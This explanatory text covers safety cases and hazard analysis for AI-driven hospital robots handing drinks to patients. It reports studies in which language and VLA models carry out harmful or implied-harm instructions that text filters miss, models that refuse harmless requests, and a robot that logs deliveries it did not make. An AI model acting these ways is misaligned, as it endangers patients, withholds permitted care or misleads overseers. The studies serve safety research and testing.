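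Unlike a safety case, a certificate records that an assessor found a product to meet a standard on a certain date, usually without giving the reasoning. The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* draws the same contrast. Under a compliance approach, people assume that a technology is safe if it follows the relevant standards, whereas whoever writes a safety case has to show that the relevant risks are understood and under control.

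Hospitals keep risk registers, which list hazards with a rating and a control for each. A register gives no reason to believe that the list is complete or that the controls work together. A benchmark score is only one piece of evidence, and a maker who uses it must argue that the benchmark resembles the ward.

### Goal Structuring Notation in words

A safety case for a real product can run to hundreds of pages, so engineers often draw its argument as a diagram. The most common system for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists its six elements:

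- a *goal* is a claim about the system, drawn as a rectangle;
- a *strategy* is the way of splitting a goal into smaller goals, drawn as a parallelogram;
- a *solution* is a reference to evidence, drawn as a circle;
- *context* tells the reader how to interpret a goal or strategy;
- an *assumption* is something taken to hold without proof;
- a *justification* explains why a claim or a step in the reasoning is acceptable.

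The main goal is at the top, and arrows lead down from it. In the corridor example, the goal "the robot will not injure anyone" might lead to the strategy "argue over each hazard", and then to separate smaller goals for collisions, falling boxes and trapped fingers. Each branch continues until a goal is narrow enough for a test report to support it directly. A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, so reviewers can quickly see which goals still lack support.

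A neatly diagrammed safety case can still contain a bad argument, so *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checks a case for both validity and soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if those premises are also true. Splitting "no injuries" into collisions, boxes and fingers is invalid without the premise that these are the only ways the robot can injure people, which in practice is the hardest premise to support.

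### Safety cases before robots

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues describe how other industries did the same after their own disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. Regulators in these industries set the goal and leave it to the builder to show how the design meets it. This suits technologies such as VLA models, which change faster than committees can write detailed rules.

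The closest precedent in American medical regulation is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps between 2005 and 2009, including deaths, and many of the problems lay in software and confusing controls. In its final guidance of December 2014, the agency recommended that makers include a safety case in their applications. An FDA reviewer could therefore read a safety case for a robot without learning a new method. But a pump does one thing, and an engineer can check its flow rate against the rate the nurse entered, whereas there is no comparable number for checking whether a robot has handed someone a drink safely.

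In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has used clinical safety cases since 2009. Its standard DCB0129 covers the makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use them. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a maker can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital must reassess the product in its own circumstances. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessment. This division would suit robots well because the maker understands hardware such as the gripper, while the hospital knows about risks to particular patients, such as those who cannot swallow.

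The standards cover products that provide "electronic information for health and social care purposes". A robot that only hands over a cup might fall outside that definition, but one that reads the patient's record first or enters the drink in a fluid chart would probably fall within it.

Health bodies still only have to "have regard to" the two standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although Oskrochi and colleagues call both mandatory. Parliament has created a stronger duty to comply, which has been in force since July 2025 and since February 2026 can also extend to IT suppliers. This duty will probably apply only to future versions of the standards. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not deal adequately with artificial intelligence. Its consultation on revising them closed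 on 11 September 2026.

Many NHS organisations do not produce the safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them in early 2025 and counted 14,747 deployments of digital products. Among the deployments with usable data, 17.3 per cent had both safety cases and 70.1 per cent had neither. A product without a safety case is not necessarily dangerous, and the researchers did not assess the quality of existing cases. But a hospital that has no safety case for its existing software is unlikely to write a good one for a robot.

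### York's guidance, from the ethics to the model

Much of the method for building safety cases for learned systems comes from the University of York. Its guidance for machine-learning components, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages. The developer defines the component's role in the larger system, sets its safety requirements, and then justifies the data, the training, the testing and the deployment. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

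Habli and colleagues illustrate this with software that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. On past patient cases, the original model recommended such a change 35 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The developers retrained the model with a penalty for sudden changes and altered one of its inputs, and the figure fell to 8 per cent. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a safety case would have to explain why it was acceptable. The developers could write this penalty because they could express the hazard as one number. It would be harder to write one that trains a VLA model not to startle a patient.

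A second York method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole machine and its surroundings. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. The developer must support this claim both inside and outside the operating conditions for which the robot was tested, because the robot will eventually leave them. SACE also requires a separate *confidence argument* for weak points. For example, the developer must explain who compiled the list of hazards, how they did it, and why anyone should believe the list is complete.

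The BIG argument of 2025 (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") joins these methods into one structure with the following levels, from the top down:

1. **Ethical acceptability.** The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected.
2. **The system.** The robot, its safety layer, the staff and the ward together keep the risk from each hazard acceptable. SACE supplies this part.
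3. **The model.** The learned component meets the safety requirements that the system level assigns to it. For a model with a specific purpose, AMLAS supplies this part. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues about its capabilities and the controls on them.

The ethical level can change the outcome for task B. One of its claims is that no group bears the risks without sharing in the benefits. Suppose a ward excludes patients with swallowing problems from the robot's service, and the hospital then cuts a nursing post because the robot saves time. Those patients would wait longer for a drink and get nothing in return, even if the robot never made a mistake.

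A VLA model does not fit neatly into the third level, because its developers build it by adapting a general-purpose model. The BIG structure allows for this with an optional link between the general-purpose and specific arguments. But the published arguments about general-purpose models mostly concern misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which has little bearing on whether a gripper closes properly on a cup. Habli and colleagues add that this work is at an early stage and has not had independent scrutiny. The AMLAS data stage is also difficult to satisfy, because a robot maker that buys a pretrained model cannot justify training data it has never seen.

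The York thesis by Aftab (2025), *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, covers the related problem of software that talks to patients. Aftab classifies how such software fails, derives safety requirements for the system, the model and the data, and builds a safety case in GSN. One case study is of an agent that NHS hospitals already use. Stakeholders assessed the method in interviews, and the findings suggest that it helps identify failures that depend on context. The thesis could help with failures in the spoken half of task B, such as the robot mishearing "no" as "now", but it does not cover the robot's arm.

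### Safety case patterns for VLA models that drive

The most directly relevant work on VLA models comes from cars. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents RAISE, a method for vehicles that accept instructions in ordinary language. Like any self-driving car, a car with a VLA model can misread the road, but it can also read the road correctly and then obey a passenger who tells it to do something dangerous, such as reversing while someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues worry about instructions such as orders to turn, accelerate, overtake or drive on at a yellow light.

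RAISE starts with a hazard analysis that is standard in the car industry. The analyst lists what the system is supposed to do, how each function could go wrong, and the situations in which that could happen. The analyst then rates each combination by how severe it is, how likely it is, and how well someone could still control it, and sets a safety goal for each of the most serious ones. Yu and colleagues add a list of "safe events", which are instructions the car should follow and their expected results, because otherwise a car that refused every instruction would look safe.

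They then provide two templates for the argument, with blanks for the details of a particular vehicle. In the first, the analyst argues that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and in the second, that it accepts suitable ones. Both templates split the claim by driving situation, because "turn left" may be safe on an empty road and deadly at a busy junction. The analyst keeps splitting claims until evidence from the vehicle's documentation can support each one.

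Yu and colleagues tried the method on SimLingo, a VLA model that drives using only a camera. They gave it five functions, one of which was rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, U-turns and reversing. The top claim was that SimLingo is safe enough to use, in the context of a car driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The claims below it covered handling the camera images, rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones.

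Yu and colleagues do not report how often SimLingo refused dangerous instructions. The trial therefore shows that engineers can write such an argument for a VLA model, but it provides little evidence about whether SimLingo is safe. Part of the argument also applies only to the simulator. One reason for accepting safe instructions was that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which is a scoring rule unrelated to harm. Yu and colleagues plan to extend the templates to ambiguous and malicious instructions.

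### From the road to the bedside

The basic division between instructions to refuse and instructions to follow would still apply to a hospital robot, but much of the rest would need to change.

On the road, a camera can usually show what makes an instruction dangerous, such as a pedestrian behind the car. No camera can show that Mr Khan had a stroke on Tuesday and inhales thin fluids, so for task B the context has to include his patient record, and the safety case needs a claim that the record is right. Hospital records often lag behind events. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intensive care in which nurses sometimes had good reason to start a drug before the doctor had written the prescription. Similarly, a nurse may know that a patient choked at breakfast but not have recorded it by ten o'clock.

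The templates also lack a claim about what happens after the robot accepts a suitable instruction. Yu and colleagues give their safe events no risk rating because they consider them free of hazards. That would be a mistake at the bedside, because even when "Give her the water" is the right instruction for the right patient, the robot can press the cup against her teeth. A hospital version needs a third template for physical contact, covering force, speed, and what the arm does if the patient moves.

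Refusing an instruction can also cause harm. A car that ignores "overtake now" arrives later, but a patient may become dehydrated if her robot keeps refusing to give her a drink. It may also be unclear whose instruction the robot should follow. A nurse, a visitor and the patient may each say something different, and the patient can change her mind when the cup is halfway to her mouth.

Finally, the rating for how well someone could still control the situation would be much worse, because a weak patient may be unable to push a robot arm away, whereas a driver can brake. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) makes this point about healthcare robots in general, and concludes that they need better oversight and protection during operation than ordinary robots.

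There appears to be no published safety case for a VLA model in healthcare, at least among research preprints, though a company may have written one and kept it confidential. The closest work is *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which covers a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives mapped the procedure together. The team then analysed the hazards with two established methods and derived safety requirements from the results, several of which reduce the need for a person to react correctly at the right moment. A safety case builds on this kind of analysis, but the paper does not make the full argument.

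### A skeleton for task B

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim name the version of the model, the robot's body, the task, the setting, who has authority over the robot, and the criteria for acceptable risk. For handing a drink to a patient in bed, it might look like this:

> Robot R, with gripper G and model version 4.1, is acceptably safe for handing a lidded cup of up to 150 ml of cool water to an adult on Ward 6 who is awake, sitting up and allowed ordinary fluids, at a nurse's request, between 8 am and 8 pm, while a nurse can reach the bed within 30 seconds.

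The claim is deliberately narrow. Cool water cannot scald and a lid limits spills, so these two easy restrictions leave the safety case with much less to prove. "Acceptably safe" still needs a definition, such as a maximum rate of injuries compared with the way patients get their drinks now. The hospital should set that limit before testing starts, because a maker who chooses it afterwards is likely to choose whatever rate the robot achieved.

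The condition that a nurse can reach the bed within 30 seconds is the weakest part of the safety case. Hospitals want robots because they are short of nurses, and a nurse is least likely to arrive in time on a short-staffed ward. If the hospital cannot guarantee the condition when staff are short, it has to switch the robot off just when it would be most useful.

Six sub-claims support the top claim. The last column gives one *defeater* for each, meaning a fact that would make the sub-claim false or its evidence worthless.

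| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | One thing that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** the team has found the important hazards and each has a control | A hazard analysis with nurses, swallowing specialists and patients, linking every hazard to a control | Patients grab the arm to pull themselves up, and nobody listed this |
| **Reliability:** dangerous failures are rarer than the agreed limit | Enough trials with version 4.1 in realistic rooms, counting every attempt | The testers left out the attempts they had to interrupt |
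| **Change of setting:** the ward resembles the test rooms, or the robot detects the difference and declines | Comparison of ward and test conditions, plus trials that deliberately go beyond the limits | The hospital buys transparent cups, which the cameras often miss |
| **Protection while working:** separate safeguards limit force and speed and notice an attempt that is going wrong | Measured contact forces, and tests with deliberate faults | The safeguard uses the same camera as the VLA model, and the lens is dirty |
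| **Recovery:** after a stop, the robot reaches a safe state and help arrives in time | Interruptions at every stage of the handover, with timed responses by ward staff | The stopped arm blocks the nurse's way to a choking patient |
| **Learning from failures:** staff and maker learn of failures and near misses and act on them | Comparison of the robot's log with what independent observers saw | The robot records a delivery when the cup is on the floor |

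The defeater in the last row resembles the false delivery reports in the Nebraska study. Such an error would weaken the argument in more than one row, because a maker that counts successes from the robot's log would also overestimate the robot's reliability.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the same cause could undermine several parts of it. A calculation shows how much this matters. Let $D$ be the event that the VLA model makes a dangerous movement during a handover, and $M$ the event that the safety layer misses it. The probability that both happen is

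$$P(D \text{ and } M) = P(D) \times P(M \mid D)$$

where $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of a miss when the movement is dangerous. Suppose the model makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 handovers, and in separate laboratory tests the safety layer misses one dangerous movement in 100. Multiplying the two figures gives one uncontrolled movement in 100,000 handovers.

Now suppose that a dirty lens causes half of the dangerous movements on the ward, and that the safety layer uses the same camera and misses all of the movements caused by the dirty lens. $P(M \mid D)$ is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.505$, and the robot makes an uncontrolled movement about once in 2,000 handovers. This rate is about 50 times the first estimate, although the model is as reliable as before and both test reports are accurate. The remedy is to give the safety layer its own sensor, such as a force sensor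 in the wrist, and to repeat the fault tests with a dirty lens.

A defeated sub-claim does not always end the project. If the robot fails with transparent cups, the maker can exclude them from the operating conditions, and the rest of the argument may still hold. But if nobody can reach a choking patient in time after the robot stops, no improvement in the other five rows can make up for it.

### Does writing a safety case make anyone safer?

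The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach their conclusion. Starting from "the robot is safe" and working downwards can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this criticism in 2011. RAISE, for example, requires the analyst to find suitable evidence for every claim at the bottom of the diagram, but has no step for finding evidence against one.

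The standard example of a safety case going wrong is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as form-filling. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but accept that this can happen. They also acknowledge critics who say that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible.

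Supporters reply that a good process can counter the bias. The first remedy is to search for defeaters deliberately, ideally by paying someone to find them. Several research groups have tried using language models for this. The models may produce useful suggestions cheaply, but they may also miss the same defeaters as the engineers. The table above may be incomplete too, because it lists the defeaters that come to mind easily and may omit the one that injures a patient.

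The second remedy is review by someone with no stake in the answer. For a hospital robot in England, the clinical safety officer would do much of that work. A follow-up to the NHS survey found an average of one full-time officer per organisation, according to a summary in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (August 2026). The time available is probably less than that, since most officers also have other duties. An NHS trust uses 107 digital products on average, according to Oskrochi and colleagues, so the officer would have to divide their attention between a robot with a learned controller and about a hundred other systems. Outside reviewers could help, but the hospital would have to pay for them.

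The third remedy is to keep the case up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system is retired. An expiry date can enforce this. In a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, about an AI system with permission to merge changes, the claim expires after three months, and the system loses its permission whenever the underlying model changes, until someone rechecks it. Under the same rules, the robot in task B would stop handing out drinks on the day version 4.2 arrived and start again only after new tests. If those tests take four months and the maker releases a new version every three months, the hospital will have to skip versions or go without the robot.

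## Hazards: how a robot's action can harm a patient

A safety case depends on its list of hazards, because nobody can test or control a danger that nobody has thought of. In task B, the robot hands a drink to a patient in bed. The gripper may hit the patient's mouth, which is a *physical* hazard because the movement itself can injure. The robot may also hand the cup over perfectly to someone who cannot swallow thin fluids safely. This is a *semantic* hazard, because a correctly performed movement is wrong for this patient. Finally, a visitor may ask the robot to give a drink to a patient who must fast before an operation. This is an *instructed* hazard, because the danger starts with a request, whether malicious or mistaken.

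These kinds of hazard overlap but need different safeguards. For example, a force sensor can detect a blow to the mouth but not a patient inhaling water while drinking.

### Collision, crushing and dropping

In task A, carrying supplies, the robot can knock someone over or drop a box on a foot, and in task B it can trap fingers between the cup and the bed rail. In task C, turning a patient, it can also use too much force or cause the patient to fall out of bed. According to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, industrial robots most often injure people by clamping and squeezing them. This is a concern at the bedside, where rails, mattresses and walls leave a patient little room to pull away.

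For a simple collision, the peak force is roughly

$$F_{\max} \approx v\sqrt{m\,c}$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $m$ is the moving mass that the person effectively feels, and $c$ is the stiffness of the tissue. Halving the speed halves the force, but halving the mass reduces it by only about 29 per cent. Slowing the arm down is therefore the cheapest protection. Thin tissue over bone is stiffer than muscle, so an emaciated patient may receive a larger force than a healthy adult from the same movement.

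### How engineers derived the contact force limits

The usual limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which work unfenced beside people in factories. ISO has since incorporated it into its main standard for industrial robot systems. The specification treats every unintended contact as a hazard, allows no injuries, and sets limits at the onset of pain for 29 points on the body.

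Some of those limits come from a study in which researchers pressed a small metal block against 100 volunteers. The limits for blunt contact were estimates from older literature, and the people who wrote the specification considered them preliminary. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) set out to replace those estimates with measurements. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body, using a hand-cranked press for slow squeezing and a pendulum for impacts. Each volunteer ended the test when the pressure became slightly painful.

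For each point on the body, the team fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln y - \beta_0)/\alpha}}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of people who have felt pain once the force reaches $y$ newtons, $\beta_0$ sets the middle of the curve, and $\alpha$ sets its spread. For a blunt object pressing slowly on the jaw muscle, $\beta_0$ is 3.16 and $\alpha$ is 0.49, so half of all people feel pain by $e^{3.16}$, or about 24 newtons. The team set its limit at the force where $P(y) = 0.75$, the same percentile that ISO/TS 15066 uses for squeezing. This gives $e^{3.16 + 0.49 \ln 3}$, or about 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four kilograms.

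So three quarters of people feel pain at the limit. On the same curve, a limit of about 6 newtons would spare 95 per cent of people, although this estimate is rough because it comes from the tail of a curve fitted to 18 people. Even the 40-newton figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 23 to 77 newtons.

The studies' results also differ. Behrens and colleagues repeated the metal-block tests on 11 people. The 90th percentiles from the 100-person study were on average nearly three times as high as theirs, and nearly seven times as high for the abdomen. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* likewise puts the onset of pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a study of impacts on 37 people, attributes the large differences between studies to how researchers applied the force.

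Healthy adults probably have a margin between pain and injury. Behrens and colleagues injured nobody in their study, and they cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain starts.

### Frail skin, fractures and attached lines

Nobody has shown that this margin exists for patients. Behrens and colleagues recruited people aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone whose health might cause complications. Their doctors would not allow tests on the neck muscle even in healthy volunteers, so the team estimated the neck limit by multiplying the temple limit by 1.2. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve pendulum impact tests on very old people with brittle bones, so direct evidence for such patients may never exist.

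The limits also assume that pain comes before injury. A patient who is sedated, or who has nerve damage from diabetes, may feel nothing while the gripper bruises her hand. Fragile skin can tear when something drags across it. The press measured force along only one axis, so the study did not establish how much sideways force is safe. If a patient has a recent fracture, a gentle push in the wrong direction may do more damage than a harder push elsewhere.

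A robot can also harm a patient without touching them, by pulling on a tube or line. If the arm catches a drip line, it may pull out the needle with a force too small to register as a collision.

These limits do not fit task C because they concern accidental contact, and turning a patient requires pushing her. The proposed limit for slow, blunt pressure on the pelvic bone is 90 newtons. A nurse may well push harder than that to roll a heavy adult, though with open hands that spread the load. For this task, a maker would need limits on pressure, duration and sideways force, derived for patients who cannot move themselves. For tasks A and B, the factory limits are useful as an upper bound that the robot should stay well below. The size of that margin is a clinical judgement that must be justified in the safety case.

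### The right movement for the wrong patient

A robot can stay within every force limit and still hand water to the wrong patient. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error with pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement, one harmless and the other dangerous, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. The pairing helps distinguish a robot that recognises the danger from one that only looks safe because it is clumsy and drops the knife.

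The team trained four VLA models on harmless tasks only and tested them in a simulator on ten pairs of harmless and dangerous tasks. As the models became better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 36 per cent of the harmless trials and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones. In 61 per cent of the dangerous trials, it reached the point where it was about to complete the task.

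Chen and colleagues then tested π0 on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and safe substitutes for the dangerous materials. They ran 100 trials for each instruction. The robot completed 46.0 per cent of the harmless tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. For handing objects to the baby, it completed 89 per cent of the harmless tasks and 82 per cent of the dangerous ones.

After the team added examples of refusal to the training data, dangerous completions on the real arm fell to 0.4 per cent, while harmless ones stayed about level at 47.4 per cent. The result is impressive, but the examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In the simulator, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked or sounded alike. Healthcare may involve pairs that are harder to tell apart than a toy and a knife, such as two patients with identical cups of water.

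The scenes were also domestic, and the danger was visible or named in the instruction. Chen and colleagues did not test dangers like a swallowing problem that appears only in a patient's notes.

### Harmful and mistaken requests

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) reports the most direct test of harmful instructions in healthcare. The study gave 72 language models a written description of a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, and eleven skills a robot could use. This set-up follows an earlier framework from the group that built the Nebraska attendant. Each model received 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, including physical abuse, privacy violations, theft of supplies and delays in an emergency.

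The models produced only text plans, which no robot carried out, even in a simulator. Another language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and the researchers checked 45 of its judgements by hand. On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4 per cent of cases, with a range from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent. The median was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for models with openly available parameters. The higher rate among open models is a problem for hospitals, which may prefer to run such a model on their own computers to keep patient data in the building.

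The models refused instructions to steal or destroy things more reliably than instructions to delay help in an emergency or alter a medical device, which can sound like ordinary clinical orders. One instruction was to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine immediately. That is dangerous if the order comes from a visitor, but an intensive care doctor might have good reason to give it. Because the speaker is not identified, refusing could also be a mistake. A robot on a ward needs to identify who is speaking and what that person is allowed to order.

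The models refused harmless versions of the same instructions 11.9 per cent of the time on average, and one otherwise fairly safe model refused 46.3 per cent of them.

A robot may carry out a task even when the request includes a harmful reason for it. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, October 2026) reports tests of two VLA models in a simulated kitchen. The tests kept five ordinary tasks the same and added a harmless or harmful reason to each request, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced as the aim. π0.5 completed 97.1 per cent of trials with a harmless reason and between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent with a harmful one. The other model completed none of its 560 trials with an added reason. It failed even when the reason was harmless, so the cause was an inability to handle the longer sentence rather than caution.

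Neither model can refuse in words, so developers often put a separate text filter in front of such models. Karne and Balaji tested three filters, which flagged 92 to 98 per cent of the requests that stated the harm openly but at most 6 per cent of those that implied it. Human readers recognised the harmful intent in 82 per cent of the implied cases. Even after the researchers adjusted them for robot instructions, the filters missed 50 to 90 per cent of the implied cases, at a false alarm rate of 1 to 3 per cent.

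On a ward, implied harm will rarely involve malice. A tired nurse might say, "She coughed all through breakfast, but she's thirsty, so give her some water," without realizing that the cough is a warning sign. A robot that responds only to "give her some water" would not ask about the cough, as a colleague probably would.

### Unequal treatment of disabled people

A robot may also treat some patients worse than others without being told to. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested this using only text in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), with two language models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They described a robot's task, inserted a word for a person's disability, ethnicity or other characteristic, and calculated which option the model gave the highest probability.

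GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in a manufacturing task, and chose a sad expression for the robot to show when meeting them. It also predicted that autistic people would want the robot to keep its distance. In task B, a robot that kept its distance might hold the cup out of reach. Both models tended to give able-bodied people low priority for rescue, so the bias did not always go against disabled people.

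In separate text-based tests, Azeem and colleagues found that language models accepted dangerous instructions, including some to take away people's mobility aids. Someone who means no harm could give such an instruction. For example, a cleaner might ask a supply robot to clear the walking frames and sticks from beside the beds, and a patient who then gets up at night without her frame may fall.

Azeem and colleagues did not test the models on a robot, and their results do not show how current models behave. They assumed that the model has information about a person's disability. In a hospital it often would, because the obvious way to prevent semantic errors is to give the robot access to the patient's record. A maker who does this should also test whether a diagnosis changes how quickly, closely or often the robot serves someone.

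### Would better general models remove semantic hazards?

Some developers expect semantic hazards to disappear as general models improve, and there is evidence for this view. Nakao and Takemoto found that larger and newer models violated the ethical principles less often, and that size and release date had independent effects among open models. The newest models they tested date from April 2026, so current ones may do better still. Any good language model can already explain why thin fluids are dangerous for some stroke patients.

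But robots do not necessarily act on that knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that a general vision-language model could recognise many of the hazards, including all the electrical ones, while VLA models carried out the dangerous tasks anyway. They suspect that training on robot movements suppresses or bypasses the relevant knowledge. Improving dexterity alone increases the danger, because a more capable robot can complete more harmful tasks, such as delivering a cup to the wrong person. Specialised medical training did not reliably help in Nakao and Takemoto's tests, where only 7 of 14 medical models violated the principles less often than their general counterparts.

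Training also cannot teach a VLA model to distinguish between patients when its inputs are identical. Suppose two patients look the same to the camera, the robot starts from the same position, and the nurse says the same words about each, but only one can swallow safely. The model must assign the same probabilities to the same movements for both. If 2 of 20 such patients cannot swallow safely, the robot can give all 20 a drink and endanger 2, or refuse all 20 and needlessly leave 18 thirsty.

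A better model would know which fact was missing and look for it. It could notice a tin of thickening powder on the locker, read the sign above the bed, consult the record or ask the nurse. This is a good reason to want stronger models, but it works only if the hospital provides access to the record and staff keep it up to date. Karne and Balaji similarly argue that adding a camera to a safety monitor may not help if the decisive context is not visible in the scene.

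Better models will therefore probably remove many visible hazards, such as the knife and the baby, if developers also train them to refuse unsafe requests. The maker can't rely on a better model for hazards that depend on hidden facts, and needs either a reliable connection to the patient's record or a nurse who checks before each drink.

### Rating hazards under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, gives makers a procedure for dealing with all these dangers. The maker starts with the intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and works out the sequence of events that could expose a person to each one. The standard calls such exposure a *hazardous situation*. For example, a cup of water creates a hazardous situation when it moves from the kitchen to the hand of a patient who cannot swallow safely.

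The maker then estimates how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. The probability has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2$$

$P_1$ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and $P_2$ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot gives one drink in 500 to a patient who must not have it, and that one in 20 of those drinks causes a serious lung infection. The risk is then one infection per 10,000 drinks, so a robot that serves 60 drinks a day would cause an infection about every five and a half months.

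The standard does not define which risks are acceptable, so the maker must set criteria in advance. The maker must then reduce any risk that exceeds them, first through safer design, then protective devices, and only then warnings and training. A lid on a cup is therefore better than a sensor that detects spills, and both are better than a warning label for nurses.

For a VLA model, $P_1$ is the difficult probability to estimate because nobody can calculate it from the network's parameters. ISO's companion guidance advises makers who cannot estimate a probability to judge the risk by severity alone. In task B, they would treat giving a drink to the wrong patient as a serious risk until trials show that it is rare.

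### Task B as a control loop

ISO 14971 does not prescribe one way to find hazards. Many teams ask what happens when each component breaks, but nothing breaks in the most worrying cases above. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed, instead examines how the system is controlled. It treats accidents as the result of commands that were unsafe in the circumstances, even if every part worked as designed.

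The method has four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as choking, injury and dehydration, and the hazards that lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, and with what feedback. In task B, the nurse instructs the robot, the VLA model sends movements to the arm's controller, and the arm moves the cup. Feedback comes from the cameras, the force sensor, the patient's words and what the nurse sees.

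In the third step, the analyst checks whether each command could be dangerous if the controller omitted it, gave it at all, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. For example, if the controller never commands the gripper to open, a weak patient may pull on the cup and drag herself towards the edge of the bed. If it opens the gripper before she has a firm hold, the water spills into her lap.

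The last step is to look for causes, especially false beliefs. The robot may mistake a hand resting against the cup for a grip, or the nurse may believe the robot has checked the record when the robot has no access to it. The following table gives some results for task B.

| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with unsafe swallowing receives ordinary water | The record is out of date, or the robot doesn't consult it | Choking or a lung infection | Check the record before each drink; a nurse confirms at the bedside |
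| Fasting patient receives a drink | The robot obeys a visitor | A delayed operation, or inhaled vomit under anaesthetic | Accept requests for drinks only from identified staff |
| Gripper opens too early | The patient's hand hides the cup from the camera | A soaked patient, or a scald from a hot drink | Lidded cups and cool drinks; open only when the force sensor registers a steady pull |
| Gripper opens too late | The designers set the required pull for a strong adult | A fall from the bed | Set the pull with frail volunteers; keep the bed rail up |
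| Arm keeps moving as the patient leans forward | The model is following an old image | A bruised face or broken tooth | Offer the cup slowly, at chest height |
| Arm catches a drip line | The cameras miss thin, transparent tubing | Bleeding or a missed dose | Approach from the side without lines |
| No drink arrives | The robot refuses wrongly, or reports a delivery it did not make | Dehydration | Alert a nurse to every refusal; check separately that the patient has the cup |

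Simple design choices such as the lid work even when the model misjudges the scene, but the choking hazard in the first row has no such remedy. Giving everyone thickened drinks would prevent some choking, but many patients dislike them and might drink less.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so the maker has to return to the ISO 14971 analysis and rate each row. Swallowing would probably rank first, because the harm can be fatal and the robot's sensors may show a perfect delivery.

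## Reliability: how many trials a safety claim needs

To show that a hazard such as choking is rare, a maker has to count how often it leads to harm. *Reliability* is the probability that the robot does the task as specified in one trial, under stated conditions. The *harm rate* is the probability that one trial injures somebody under the same conditions. For task B, handing a drink to a patient in bed, the conditions would be those in the safety case, such as a lidded cup and a patient who is awake and sitting up.

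A success rate measures reliability and can be a poor guide to the harm rate. Suppose one robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts to give a patient a drink, and in the other ten it stops at arm's length and calls a nurse. A second robot succeeds in 999 of 1,000 attempts and hits the patient in the mouth in the remaining one, so it is far more reliable than the first but also more dangerous.

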